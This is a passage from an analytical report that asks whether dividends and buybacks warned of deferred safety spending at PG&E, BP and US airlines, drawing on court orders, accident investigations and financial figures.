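| 2016 | 0.9 | About 280,000 | 362 |
| 2017 | 1.0 | No figure | 501 |

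A hazard tree here is one that is dead, diseased or damaged at the root and might hit a line before the next inspection. The fire count includes any that spread more than a metre, and most were tiny. There were 435 fires in 2015, of which only 16 burned more than 10 acres and 106 were caused by falling trees or branches.

PG&E's *2014 Annual Report* lists a dividend of $1.82 a share for both 2013 and 2014, although net income rose from $828 million to $1.45 billion. In 2013 the company lost $392 million of earnings to what it called "natural gas matters", mostly the aftermath of San Bruno. Maintaining the dividend used up nearly all of that year's profit, and the same happened in 2015. PG&E therefore showed the warning sign of a dividend protected through bad years.

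PG&E's tree work in those years does not fit the pattern as well. William Alsup, the judge who took over PG&E's probation, told the company at a hearing in April 2019 that it had "pumped out $4.5 billion in dividends and let the tree budget wither". But by PG&E's count, it dealt with about eight times as many hazard trees in 2016 as in a typical year before the drought. That count doesn't measure spending, since a cheap removal counts the same as an expensive one, but it seems unlikely that a shrinking budget could have paid for so much work.

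The danger was also growing. State and federal agencies estimated that drought and bark beetles killed 129 million trees in California from 2010 to 2017, including 62 million in 2016 alone. PG&E could multiply its tree work and still fall further behind. It admitted that in June 2017, four months before the fires, it had not yet dealt with 3,962 trees it had identified as hazardous in 2016. These were less than 2% of the number it worked on in 2016, but they are a clear case of deferred safety spending because its own inspectors had marked them.

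PG&E's tree count may also be unreliable, because the court's monitor later found ten cases in which the company's records listed tree work as done when nobody had done it.

### Checking the $4.5 billion

Press reports of Alsup's dividend figure disagree about both the amount and the period. KQED's *Judge Would Block Shareholder Dividends as Part of Probation Conditions* reports that he said at a January 2019 hearing that PG&E had paid $4.5 billion "in the last five years". KQED corrected the amount in that story. In April, Courthouse News quoted him as saying PG&E had paid $4.5 billion "last year", and an Associated Press story carried by Infotel (2019) assigned all of it to 2017. *PG&E Must Trim Trees Before Paying Investors, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2019) gives the total as $4.1 billion.

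PG&E paid roughly $4.3 billion in dividends from 2013 to 2017, so Alsup's figure of $4.5 billion is about right for the last five years in which the company paid dividends. The total for the five years before the January hearing is lower, because PG&E paid nothing in 2018. The company cannot have paid $4.5 billion in 2017 alone, because its net income that year was $1.66 billion.

Another possible error is to add the utility's dividends to its parent's. That would count much of the same money twice, because most of the utility's dividends went to the parent, which used them to pay its own shareholders. According to Reorg's (2019) summary of Alsup's March 2019 order, the utility paid dividends of $925 million in 2016 and $798 million in 2017, and the parent paid $921 million and $1 billion in the same years.

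A larger difficulty is that PG&E says its investors put in $6.5 billion from 2012 to 2017, which would be $1.4 billion more than they received. The parent issued $801 million of shares in 2015 and $842 million in 2016, so the other four years must have averaged about $1.2 billion for that total to be right. Even if the total is wrong, the $5.1 billion in dividends is a gross figure, and Alsup treated it as if the company could have kept all of it without losing any of the money coming in.

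The dividends were nevertheless large compared with the cost of the wildfire work. PG&E's plan for 2019 included at least $1.7 billion to remove 375,000 trees, clear vegetation along 2,450 miles of line, and inspect poles and towers. Its parent company's dividends for 2016 and 2017 totaled $1.9 billion. The items Boeing refused cost very little compared with its payouts to shareholders. PG&E's wildfire work was on the same scale as its dividends, so shareholders would have noticed the cut if dividends had been reduced to fund it.

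PG&E could have asked the CPUC to let it charge customers for more tree work. Instead, in testimony filed in May 2015, its risk director described the existing programme as robust and wrote that further reducing tree-related power failures would take more investment than PG&E was making. She explained that, with limited resources, the company had to decide when to stop reducing a risk. PG&E later defended this as reasonable for its time, because the CPUC's 2012 fire maps, which also underestimated the danger, had marked only one county in its territory, Santa Barbara, as a high fire threat.

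### The fires and the dividend ban

In October 2017 fires burned through the wine country north of San Francisco. CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, found that PG&E had started 17 of the 21 major ones, which killed 22 people and destroyed 3,256 structures. It traced at least three to breaches of the state's tree-clearance law. In June 2019 the CPUC (2019) opened its own investigation after its safety staff alleged failings in how PG&E managed trees and operated equipment in severe conditions.

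PG&E suspended its dividend on 20 December 2017, according to Statista. In its *2017 Annual Report*, the company called the suspension "necessary" and focused on its potential liability for the fires. It did not suspend the dividend to pay for tree trimming.

On 8 November 2018, nearly eleven months later, the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. Because the company was still on probation for San Bruno, Alsup could add conditions to protect the public from further crimes. That same January, he found that PG&E had broken its probation by failing to properly report a settlement with county prosecutors over an earlier fire.

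In March he proposed five new conditions. PG&E would have to obey all tree-clearance laws, meet the targets in its own wildfire plan, accept unannounced inspections by the monitor, keep reliable records, and put enough money and staff into the work. The last condition would also bar it from paying dividends until it complied with the tree rules.

PG&E objected most strongly to the requirement of full compliance. It has roughly 100,000 miles of overhead line, and lightning can strike a healthy tree the day after an inspection. Alsup replied that trees take years to reach the height of the lines, so regular inspections could catch them. PG&E also argued that state regulators, rather than a federal criminal court, should decide whether it had broken state rules. It only reserved its objection to the dividend ban, since it did not intend to pay dividends while bankrupt. Mike Danko, a lawyer for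 fire victims, made a similar point when he told Insurance Journal that the ban was meaningless.

Alsup adopted the conditions on 2 April 2019. In July he asked, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Offender PG&E to Supply Information* (2019), why the company had paid out "almost five billion dollars" in dividends when it knew of its hazard trees. PG&E answered that it paid dividends to attract investors.

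The ban made shareholders wait for their money until the company had done the work. It was also easier to police than a spending rule, because dividends are public and tree-trimming budgets are not. But PG&E was paying no dividends when the ban applied, and it is hard to tell whether the ban ever stopped a payment the company would otherwise have made. The ban also lasted only as long as the probation, which expired in January 2022 (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*), whereas the limits that a regulator has since placed on Thames Water in England are permanent.

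### The finding of April 2020

A year after imposing the ban, Alsup wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020) that PG&E had "cheated on maintenance of its grid" for years so it could pay larger dividends and bonuses and give more money to politicians. By his count, fires started by the company had killed at least 108 people in three years.

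A federal judge who had supervised PG&E closely wrote that the payouts were the motive for the neglect. On its face, this goes well beyond the House committee's report on Boeing, in which the committee only repeated the argument of outside critics.

The rest of the order gives evidence of neglect. PG&E still had 22,000 trees that it had marked as hazardous but not dealt with. In 2019 the monitor's team checked more than 550 miles of line and found 3,280 risky trees that contractors had missed in recent inspections. One tree was so close to a wire that its leaves had burn marks. PG&E had by then hired more than 1,000 inspectors and about 5,000 tree trimmers through contractors, but Alsup still expected the backlog to take nearly a decade to clear.

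There is much less evidence of motive. Alsup cited no memo or budget in which managers cut tree work to protect the dividend, and no jury had considered the question. He inferred the motive from the large dividends the company paid while it had a backlog. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the same kind of coincidence in time that critics found at Boeing. The political contributions he listed were also small. PG&E reported $5.3 million for 2017 and 2018, about 0.5% of one year's dividends.

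PG&E asked Alsup to reconsider the order's new conditions, which required in-house inspectors and better records of its equipment. He held a hearing in May 2020, and in June the company, the monitor and the prosecutors filed a joint brief on the conditions (PG&E, Federal Monitor and United States Government, 2020).

Alsup also pointed out that PG&E faced no fines under California law for failing to trim trees or repair equipment on time. This may explain the deferred work better than the dividend does. A utility that saved money on tree trimming faced no financial penalty until a fire started, and in most years the fires were small. He proposed fines, and bonuses that depended on meeting every wildfire target. PG&E had met 46 of its 53 internal safety targets the year before, so under his proposal the executives would have received no bonuses.

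Some of the improvement in safety came from shutting off power rather than from spending on maintenance. In 2019 PG&E cut the power eight times before dangerous winds, and its distribution lines started no fires that destroyed homes or killed anyone that season. Crews who checked the lines afterwards found 365 fallen trees and branches, and PG&E thought 291 of them would probably have caused sparks. The lines were still in this condition after the company had paid no dividend for two years.

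### The hook on the tower

The Camp Fire is the hardest case for Alsup's account. It began on a high-voltage transmission line whose towers rise well above the trees. A steel C-hook holding up a power line on a nearly 100-year-old tower wore through after decades of swinging in the wind, and broke. The line fell against the tower and threw sparks onto the grass. Minutes later and two miles away, a tree fell on a distribution line and started a second fire. Tree trimming was therefore relevant to the second fire, but it could not have kept the hook from breaking.

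PG&E had stopped its dividend before the fire, so anyone who took the end of payouts as a sign of improvement would have been badly wrong, as with Boeing's door plug. But the hook had been wearing out for decades, and PG&E paid dividends for most of that time. Stopping them for a year could not have undone the damage unless the company had used the money to find and replace worn hooks.

Whether this was deferred safety spending depends on what the company knew. In July 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that PG&E had known for years that its transmission lines could start fires and had repeatedly delayed work on them. Alsup ordered the company to respond to the article paragraph by paragraph. PG&E acknowledged that some equipment had reached the end of its useful life and that, after an October 2010 recommendation, it had planned to replace parts of the line where the fire began. But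 it said the project was meant to correct the height and spacing of the wires and did not include the tower with the broken hook. According to Utility Dive, PG&E told the court that deferred maintenance had not caused the fire.

If that is accurate, nobody had identified the hook as a problem, so its failure falls outside the definition of deferred safety spending. It is still strong evidence that the company's inspections were inadequate. Contractors had climbed towers on the line only days before the fire and reported no worn hooks. After the fire, inspectors found 32 hooks that needed immediate replacement. PG&E's form had only a yes-or-no question about whether this type of hardware was in poor condition. On a parallel line, three inspectors estimated the wear on one badly gouged hook at between 5% and 30%, while an expert witness estimated it at 30% to 50%, enough to require immediate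 replacement.

The way utilities earn profits is also evidence against a plot to save money on towers. A new tower adds to the rate base and earns a profit, so PG&E's shareholders stood to gain from replacing old ones if the CPUC approved. A careful inspection adds nothing to the rate base, so PG&E had an incentive to skimp on finding the worn hook, as it did with the trees.

### Was unspent money a better signal?

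For the gas business, the audit was a better measure than the dividend, at least in principle, because it compared the maintenance customers had paid for with the maintenance they got. But it came too late for San Bruno. PG&E's criminal conviction was public more than a year before the 2017 fires, so outsiders had good reason by then to distrust its maintenance, though the evidence concerned pipes and the fires involved trees. The dividend would have added nothing to that evidence.

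For the power lines, unspent money is a weaker guide to deferred safety work. PG&E was plainly doing more tree work in these years, but its tree budget had not kept up with the drought, so it could have spent the whole budget and still left thousands of dangerous trees standing. A company can also underspend without making its lines less safe, for example by negotiating a lower price for trimming the same trees. The number of marked trees still waiting for work is a more direct measure of the danger, but that figure came out only in 2019, in court.

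The fire reports that PG&E had been filing with the CPUC since 2014 were a better signal. From 2014 to 2017 PG&E reported 1,552 fires, and Southern California Edison, the large utility to its south, reported 344. PG&E called the comparison misleading. It has more than 100 million trees near its lines, against about 900,000 for Edison, and about 25,000 miles of overhead distribution line in areas of high fire risk, against 13,000. Dividing the fires by those miles gives 62 per thousand miles for PG&E and 26 for Edison. The adjustment is crude, because many of the fires were outside the high-risk areas and PG&E's forests are denser, but a gap of more than two to one would have been worth asking about before October 2017.

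None of these measures would have pointed to the C-hook, because PG&E had no unspent budget line or backlog entry for it, and the inspectors who climbed the towers had reported nothing wrong.

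## BP: payouts during cost cuts, from Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

Managers at BP's Texas City refinery, near Houston, had been warning in writing for almost three years before an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. In 2006 BP's pipelines leaked at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska. In April 2010 gas and oil burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people.

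### What BP paid its shareholders

The figures below are approximate, rounded to the nearest billion dollars, and come from the cash flow statements in BP's annual reports. The capital spending figures exclude takeovers.

| Year | Dividends ($ billion) | Buybacks ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 4 | 0 | 7 | BP takes over Amoco's refineries and sets a 25% cost target |
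| 2000 | 4 | 2 | 10 | Accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland |
| 2001 | 5 | 1 | 12 | |
| 2002 | 5 | 1 | 12 | Internal reviews of Texas City |
| 2003 | 6 | 2 | 12 | British regulator reports on Grangemouth |
| 2004 | 6 | 8 | 12 | Three major accidents at Texas City kill three people |
| 2005 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 23 March: Texas City explosion |
| 2006 | 8 | 15 | 15 | March and August: Prudhoe Bay leaks |
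| 2007 | 8 | 7 | 18 | Two reports on BP's refineries |
| 2008 | 10 | 3 | 23 | BP stops its buybacks |
| 2009 | 10 | 0 | 21 | Oil price slump; BP keeps its dividend |
| 2010 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 20 April: Deepwater Horizon. 16 June: dividend suspended |

BP's large payouts began in 2004, when oil prices were rising and the company promised to hand its surplus cash to shareholders. They came to about 130% of free cash flow in 2005 and nearly 180% in 2006, and BP covered the difference partly by selling businesses. But managers made the harshest cuts at Texas City in 1999, when BP bought back no shares and its dividend was unremarkable, so payouts would have raised suspicion only about five years later.

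Capital spending also rose over the period, so the group as a whole was not underfunding its operations to pay shareholders. However, Texas City's managers could spend only what BP's head office in London allowed.

### The explosion

Much of the evidence on the Texas City refinery comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Investigators from the board, an independent federal agency, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held 370 interviews.

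On the morning of the explosion, operators were restarting a unit that makes components for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's gauge showed the level falling when it was rising, and the high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened three relief valves. The liquid poured for six minutes into a drum whose stack was open to the air, then shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapour. An idling pickup truck probably ignited it. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

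Most refineries would have connected such a drum to a flare, which burns off escaping gas. Amoco, which owned Texas City until its merger with BP, had installed the open stack in the 1950s and replaced the drum with similar equipment in 1997. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but managers chose a cheaper option.

### Cuts and warnings, 1999 to 2005

In 1999 BP's chief executive told the merged company to cut its business units' cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining and marketing told his refinery executives that this was more of a directive than a loose target. One refinery manager thought the cut unsafe after years of earlier reductions and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City's managers nearly achieved it in one year, reducing fixed costs, which include pay, training and routine maintenance, by 23% after inflation from 1998 to 1999. They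 cut inspection and maintenance staff, fire drills and safety committee meetings. They also cut capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million, or 45%. That $33 million was less than 1% of the dividends BP paid that year.

Amoco's cost cuts had already done much of the damage to the Texas City refinery. Fixed costs fell by 52% from 1992 to 1999, and BP ran the refinery only in the last of those years. If the two percentages are on the same basis, costs had dropped by about 38% before BP took over. BP's payouts cannot explain those earlier cuts, but BP did decide to cut further at a refinery that was already run down.

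In 2002 a new director responsible for the Texas City refinery found it "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study identified more than 80 leaks of oil and gas products in two years and many overdue inspections, and recommended $235 million more for maintenance. BP's vice-president for refining then asked why the site was in such poor condition. An internal analysis dated 28 October 2002 described the refinery's problems as "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". Eleven days earlier, the same vice-president had told refinery heads that the business was in financial "crisis mode" and warned them to limit spending. The manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded responded by ruling out new training courses, among other cuts, while insisting that nobody should compromise safety.

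These documents fit the definition of deferred safety spending better than anything in the Boeing or PG&E cases, because BP's staff had identified the work, estimated the cost of some of it and named low spending as the reason it had not been done.

The refinery's managers responded in 2003 with a plan to spend $150 million over five years. Most of the work it detailed was on pipes, tanks, docks and utilities. The process units, where workers handle fuel at high temperature and pressure, got much less attention. In a maintenance review that year, the section containing the unit that later exploded scored below the minimum in 22 of 24 categories. Staff reported that tight budgets had prevented most of the follow-up work on failed equipment.

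Three major accidents followed in 2004. In March a furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that cost $30 million. Near the end of a maintenance shutdown, workers had found that the pipe was thinning, but managers restarted the unit without repairing it. In May a contractor fell to his death inside a tower, and in September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally.

By then, spending figures would have been misleading, because emergency repairs made a neglected plant look wasteful. Repenning and Sterman's grace period, the time before neglect leads to breakdowns, had ended. Maintenance spending rose by 33% over 2003 and 2004, largely because equipment kept breaking down. Solomon Associates, a firm that rates refineries, found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar plants, and managers adopted a goal of closing the 25% gap.

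Late in 2004, after the three accidents, BP's refining executives ordered another 25% cut, this time in Texas City's capital budget for 2005. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the cut restored. Texas City had just made more than $1 billion in profit in a year, more than any other BP refinery. In February 2005 its managers asked for another $41 million to be restored to the 2006 budget, roughly what BP had paid its shareholders per day in 2004.

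The 2005 cut had been in force for less than three months when the unit exploded, so it is very unlikely to have caused the equipment's condition. It is better evidence of how executives set priorities. They knew about the deaths and, by February, about a survey of 1,080 employees in which the consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's own safety plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

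### What the money would have bought

Some of the savings bear directly on the explosion of 23 March. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department's budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and its staff from 28 to eight. These figures cover several neighbouring BP sites, with the refinery accounting for about 60%. Trainers had been asking since 2000 for simulators for practising emergencies. The head of the department attributed the refusal of these requests to a lack of funding, and wrote after the explosion that the money it cost would have bought several simulators for every process unit.

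In 1999 the refinery also merged two control-room jobs into one. By 2005 one operator ran three units, which took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when all three were running steadily. Internal reviews had twice recommended a second operator for startups. On the day of the explosion there was only one, and he had worked 12 hours a day for 29 days in a row.

Other failures had little to do with money. Managers went ahead with the startup knowing that the tower's level gauge, its sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. They could have moved the trailers at very little cost. BP's rules required a safety review that would have cleared unnecessary people from the area, but nobody carried it out. Operators had let the tower fill beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups over five years, and managers never investigated.

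BP's bonus plan also encouraged managers to cut costs. Half of the bonus depended on "cost leadership" and a tenth on safety, for which the only measure was the rate of personal injuries. Executives in London had considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because that rate was low and improving.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure from BP's executives had impaired process safety at the Texas City refinery. It also found weak oversight, poor reporting of accidents and an emphasis on the wrong kind of safety. Cost-cutting was one cause among several, but the evidence for it is unusually direct.

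### The Baker panel and the question of intent

In August 2005 the board's investigators urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at all five of its US refineries. BP appointed and paid an eleven-member panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel's report (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) appeared two months before the federal report.

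The panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries and found that BP had not always provided adequate resources. It wrote that it lacked enough information to conclude whether BP had ever "intentionally withheld resources" from safety-related projects for budgetary reasons.

The panel's report differs from the federal one partly because the two groups had different aims. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame for past events or repeat the federal search for the causes of the explosion. Its members examined the condition of five refineries in 2006 to recommend improvements. The federal investigators were trying to explain one disaster, and they traced budgets and emails back to 1992. They could also blame cost cuts without showing that any executive meant to make the refinery dangerous.

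The two reports still do not fully agree. Managers at Texas City turned down simulators because of cost and chose a cheaper alternative to a flare. Both decisions look like resources withheld from safety projects for budgetary reasons, which the panel said it could not establish. Executives could reasonably reply that they thought the cheaper choice was safe enough. The federal report deserves more weight on Texas City because its investigators were assigned to trace such decisions.

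BP's funding of the panel is a weaker reason to discount its work. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt acknowledged the funding and called the work "thorough, independent, and credible". The panel's staff interviewed hundreds of workers without company lawyers present, though BP's lawyers attended interviews with senior managers.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel also explains how a company can unintentionally lose its ability to run plants safely. After the Amoco merger, BP eliminated several thousand US jobs and lost several hundred engineers by contracting out much of its refining engineering. Nothing went wrong at first, so executives apparently believed they still had the staff they needed. By the time they realised otherwise, the experienced people had gone. At the refinery in Toledo, Ohio, half of the maintenance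 workers who answered a survey disagreed that their group usually had enough staff to work safely.

### Prudhoe Bay and Deepwater Horizon

In March 2006 a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay spilled more than 200,000 gallons of oil onto the Alaskan tundra. After a second, smaller leak in August, BP shut down part of the field. It had last sent an inspection device through the first line in 1998, and had since relied on spot checks and chemicals to control corrosion. Its Alaskan subsidiary pleaded guilty to a pollution offence in 2007. Merritt told a congressional committee that year that budget and production pressures had contributed to both the Alaskan leaks and the Texas City explosion. BP spent about $15 billion on buybacks in 2006, but it had missed the inspections in years when it bought back few shares or none.

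The 2010 blowout followed a different kind of saving, made on a single well that was weeks behind schedule. BP was leasing the Deepwater Horizon from the drilling company Transocean, and each day on the well cost it about $1 million. BP's team used six centralizers, which keep a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it evenly, although computer modeling had indicated that 21 were needed. The team also sent home a crew that could have tested the cement in up to 12 hours for about $128,000. The cement failed, and the rig's crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem.

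The presidential commission on the spill listed nine decisions by BP and its contractors that increased the risk, and found that most saved time. It left open whether anyone had made them for that purpose. Its chief counsel said in November 2010 that he had not seen a single case where someone consciously put money ahead of safety. Like the Baker panel, the commission documented savings but could not establish the motive. The evidence also concerns hours of rig time, so it is only distantly related to decisions about dividends.

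BP had stopped buying back shares in 2008. In 2009 the oil price slump reduced its free cash flow to about $7 billion, but it kept its dividend at about $10 billion and told investors that it had cut its annual costs by more than $4 billion. BP, too, was protecting its dividend while it cut elsewhere. However, capital spending barely fell, and a shortage of cash does not explain a decision to save $128,000.

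On 16 June 2010, after a meeting with President Obama, BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims from the spill. It cancelled a dividend due five days later and said it would pay none for the next two quarters. Payments resumed in early 2011 at half the previous rate. Like PG&E, BP stopped its dividend because of the expected cost of an accident. Until then, many British pension funds had relied on BP for a large part of their income, which helps explain why its managers had been so reluctant to cut the dividend.

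### What the investigators blamed, and what outsiders could see

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board does not mention dividends or buybacks in its account of the cuts at Texas City, where "payouts" means staff bonuses. Its investigators trace the pressure on costs to the merger, comparisons with rival refineries and complaints that Texas City earned too little on its capital. The refinery produced 10% of BP's refining profits but used 18% of the capital spent on environmental and safety compliance. BP also had a policy of limiting capital for refining because the business was volatile. The Baker panel does not mention shareholder payouts in its summary of findings either.

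The closest evidence of a link between BP's payouts and its safety spending is a rule in its internal management framework. The rule required the chief executive to consider how the safety consequences of his actions would affect long-term shareholder value, and barred employees from replacing the shareholders' appetite for risk with their own. A company with such a rule might well favour payouts over repairs. But the rule does not show that a particular executive did so at a particular time, and capital withheld from Texas City could just as easily have gone to an oilfield as to shareholders.

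| Public before the explosion | Known only inside BP |
|---|---|
| Dividends and buybacks | The refinery's budgets |
| Group-wide savings targets | The 2002 analysis blaming low spending |
| The British report on Grangemouth | The 25% cut ordered for 2005 |
| Deaths and fires at Texas City | The employee survey and the warning of a death |

BP's cost targets were more useful than its dividend figures. In the summer of 1999, the company told investors that it planned to save about $4 billion a year by 2001. Asking where the savings would come from would have brought an outsider much closer to the problem than adding up dividends. The 25% target for individual business units would have been even more useful, since it applied regardless of each plant's condition. However, the evidence for that target is an email to staff, and it is unclear whether outsiders knew of it.

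But an outsider using either savings targets or payouts as a warning sign would have flagged ExxonMobil as well as BP. Exxon and Mobil also merged in 1999 and promised investors billions of dollars in savings. In 2006 ExxonMobil paid its shareholders about $33 billion, roughly $10 billion more than BP did. It had no disaster in those years comparable to Texas City or Deepwater Horizon.

BP's accident record was a far more specific warning than the $14 billion it paid out to shareholders in 2004. Its Grangemouth site had three serious incidents within two weeks in 2000. The British safety regulator's report, published in 2003, found that too much emphasis on short-term costs and production had led to unsafe compromises. A group of engineers including Michael Broadribb, later BP's director of process safety, wrote in 2004 that safety there was "unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions". Three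 people died at Texas City that same year. An investor could have read both accounts of Grangemouth before the Texas City explosion.

After 2007, outsiders also had the two reports on BP's refineries. These would have been a good reason to distrust the company's safety management in general, but the panel had examined only refineries, and the next disaster happened on a drilling rig.

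## US airlines, Norfolk Southern and the Washington Metro: cases that test the link

If BP's payouts were a warning sign, those of the US airlines should have been at least as worrying. The airlines spent almost all of their free cash flow on buybacks in the 2010s, yet only two people died in accidents on their scheduled flights during that decade. The Washington Metro subway has no shareholders and makes no payouts, but it fell years behind on maintenance and had two fatal accidents within six years. The freight railroad Norfolk Southern, like Boeing, made large buybacks before a disaster, but investigators found a cause that is hard to connect with the buybacks.

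### The airlines' 96%

The best-known figure on airline buybacks comes from Kochkodin's *U.S. Airlines Spent 96% of Free Cash Flow on Buybacks* (Bloomberg News, 16 March 2020), published while the airlines were seeking federal aid at the start of the pandemic. It reported that the biggest US airlines had spent 96% of their free cash flow on buybacks over the "last decade", against about 50% for the S&P 500. It gave no yearly figures, but the industry's own totals give the same figure. The table uses *From 2010-2019, U.S. Passenger Airlines Spent $424B on the Workforce* (2020), in which Airlines for America, the airlines' trade body, added up the accounts of nine airlines and the companies they had absorbed.

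| 2010 to 2019 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 189 |
| Spending on aircraft and other investments | 139 |
| Free cash flow | 50 |
| Buybacks | 48 |
| Dividends | 8 |

Buybacks were 48 out of 50, or 96%, give or take a few points for rounding. Dividends bring the payout ratio to 112%, higher than Boeing's 95% in 2018.

American Airlines accounts for much of this. It had negative free cash flow over the decade and still bought more than $12.5 billion of its own shares. The other airlines together had more than $50 billion in free cash flow and spent about $35 billion on buybacks, or at most about 71%, though United spent 80% of its own.

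The ratio was also high because the airlines put nearly three-quarters of their cash from operations into aircraft and other equipment. If they had bought fewer aircraft, their payout ratio would have been lower and their fleets older. The $189 billion is what was left after most maintenance had been paid for, so it is impossible to tell from these totals whether any airline economised on repairs.

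Airlines for America's *Safety Record of U.S. Air Carriers* reproduces accident figures from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Scheduled US airlines had two fatal accidents from 2010 to 2019, with one death in each. In the previous decade they had 17 fatal accidents and 777 deaths, including people aboard the aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001. Total accidents, most of them minor, fell much less, from 329 to 274.

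The low toll of two deaths in ten years may be partly luck, and since most of the buybacks came in the second half of the decade, any damage might have appeared later. The next US airliner crash with many deaths came in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That collision resulted from a failure to keep the aircraft apart and had no obvious connection with the maintenance budgets of the 2010s.

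### Why airlines could not easily skip maintenance

An airline's managers have much less freedom than those of the invented pipeline company, who could refuse a $1 million inspection without breaking any rule or telling anyone outside. The federal rules in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* require each airline to set up an inspection programme and follow its own maintenance manual. The manual must list every job that could endanger the aircraft if done badly, and a second qualified person must inspect that work. Only the inspection unit's own managers, or the executive responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can overrule the inspector. The airline must also keep checking whether its programme works, and the FAA, the aviation regulator, can order changes if it finds the programme inadequate.

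The FAA can also order work on a whole type of aircraft or engine. When it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other products of the same design, it issues a legally binding airworthiness directive. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an airline that has not complied must ground the aircraft or commit a new violation every time it flies. PG&E, by contrast, paid no fine for leaving a dangerous tree standing until the tree started a fire.

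Airlines do have some discretion. They write their own manuals, choose their contractors and can legally fly with certain minor faults for a limited time. But a maintenance manager who needs money for a required inspection doesn't have to persuade head office that the inspection is worth more than a buyback.

Part of the improvement came from sharing information. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) credits a joint safety team formed with the industry in 1997, along with programmes that let pilots and mechanics report mistakes without punishment. By March 2018 all 70 scheduled airlines also had the formal system that the FAA required for finding hazards and checking that their remedies worked. The agency calculates that deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in 20 years.

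The FAA was assessing its own work, and it published this account less than three months before the Lion Air crash, having certified the aircraft involved. Its dates are still useful. It puts an 83% fall in the risk of death between 1998 and 2008, when several of the largest airlines went through bankruptcy and had little to give shareholders. Airlines were thus already much safer before the large buybacks began. The rules explain how safety could survive heavy payouts, but the record can't establish that payouts did no harm, since airlines might have been safer still without them. (Economists have studied airline profits and accident rates directly.)

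### A slow rule and an engine blade

The first of the decade's two deaths exposed a weakness in this system. On 17 April 2018 a fan blade broke inside an engine of Southwest Airlines flight 1380 from New York to Dallas. Debris shattered a window, killing passenger Jennifer Riordan. NTSB's *Left Engine Failure and Subsequent Depressurization, Southwest Airlines Flight 1380* (2019) identifies the engine as a CFM56-7B, made by the joint venture CFM.

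The same type of engine had failed on another Southwest flight in August 2016, and investigators had found metal fatigue. In August 2017 the FAA proposed that airlines inspect certain blades within 18 months. CFM wanted them to finish within 12 months. According to *Southwest challenged engine maker over speed of safety checks*, a Reuters report carried by Fox Business, Southwest told the FAA in October that it did not support the shorter deadline. The FAA still had not issued the rule when Riordan died.

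The FAA had estimated the cost at $170 an engine, or $37,400 for all US airlines. Southwest called this a serious underestimate because it would have to inspect some 732 engines in one category alone, while the FAA had counted 220 nationwide. Even so, 732 inspections at $170 each come to about $124,000. The real cost would have been higher, since airlines had to take aircraft out of service and had not always tracked which blades were in which engine. But AviationPros' *American Airlines Spent $12 Billion on Stock Buybacks During Flush Times* puts Southwest's buybacks at $10.7 billion, so the airline could have afforded to inspect the engines sooner.

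This is deferred safety spending, or close to it, because the manufacturer had identified the work and the airline asked for more time. It is less clear that the delay caused a death, because a 12-month deadline running from the FAA's proposal would have ended in August 2018, four months after the accident. Southwest had also begun inspecting its blades voluntarily in November 2017, though Fortune (2018) reported that the inspections had not yet reached the engine on flight 1380.

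After the accident, the FAA gave airlines 20 days to inspect the engines that had flown the most (Fortune, 2018). The work was therefore possible in weeks once the regulator required it. The FAA was still revising the requirement eight years later. *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG's Fan Blades* (de Vries, 2026) describes a proposal to tighten inspections on 4,553 engines.

The FAA also did not always enforce its existing rules. In February 2020 the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) criticised its supervision of Southwest. The airline had made more than 150,000 flights with 88 second-hand jets whose maintenance histories nobody had confirmed, according to The Columbian's *Report faults FAA, Southwest on safety* (2020). The FAA had accepted Southwest's argument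 that the risk was low and given it more time. None of those jets crashed, which may mean that Southwest was right about the risk or that it was lucky.

### Southwest's scheduling collapse

Southwest paid heavily for one long delay. When a winter storm hit much of the United States just before Christmas 2022, other airlines recovered within days, but Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023).

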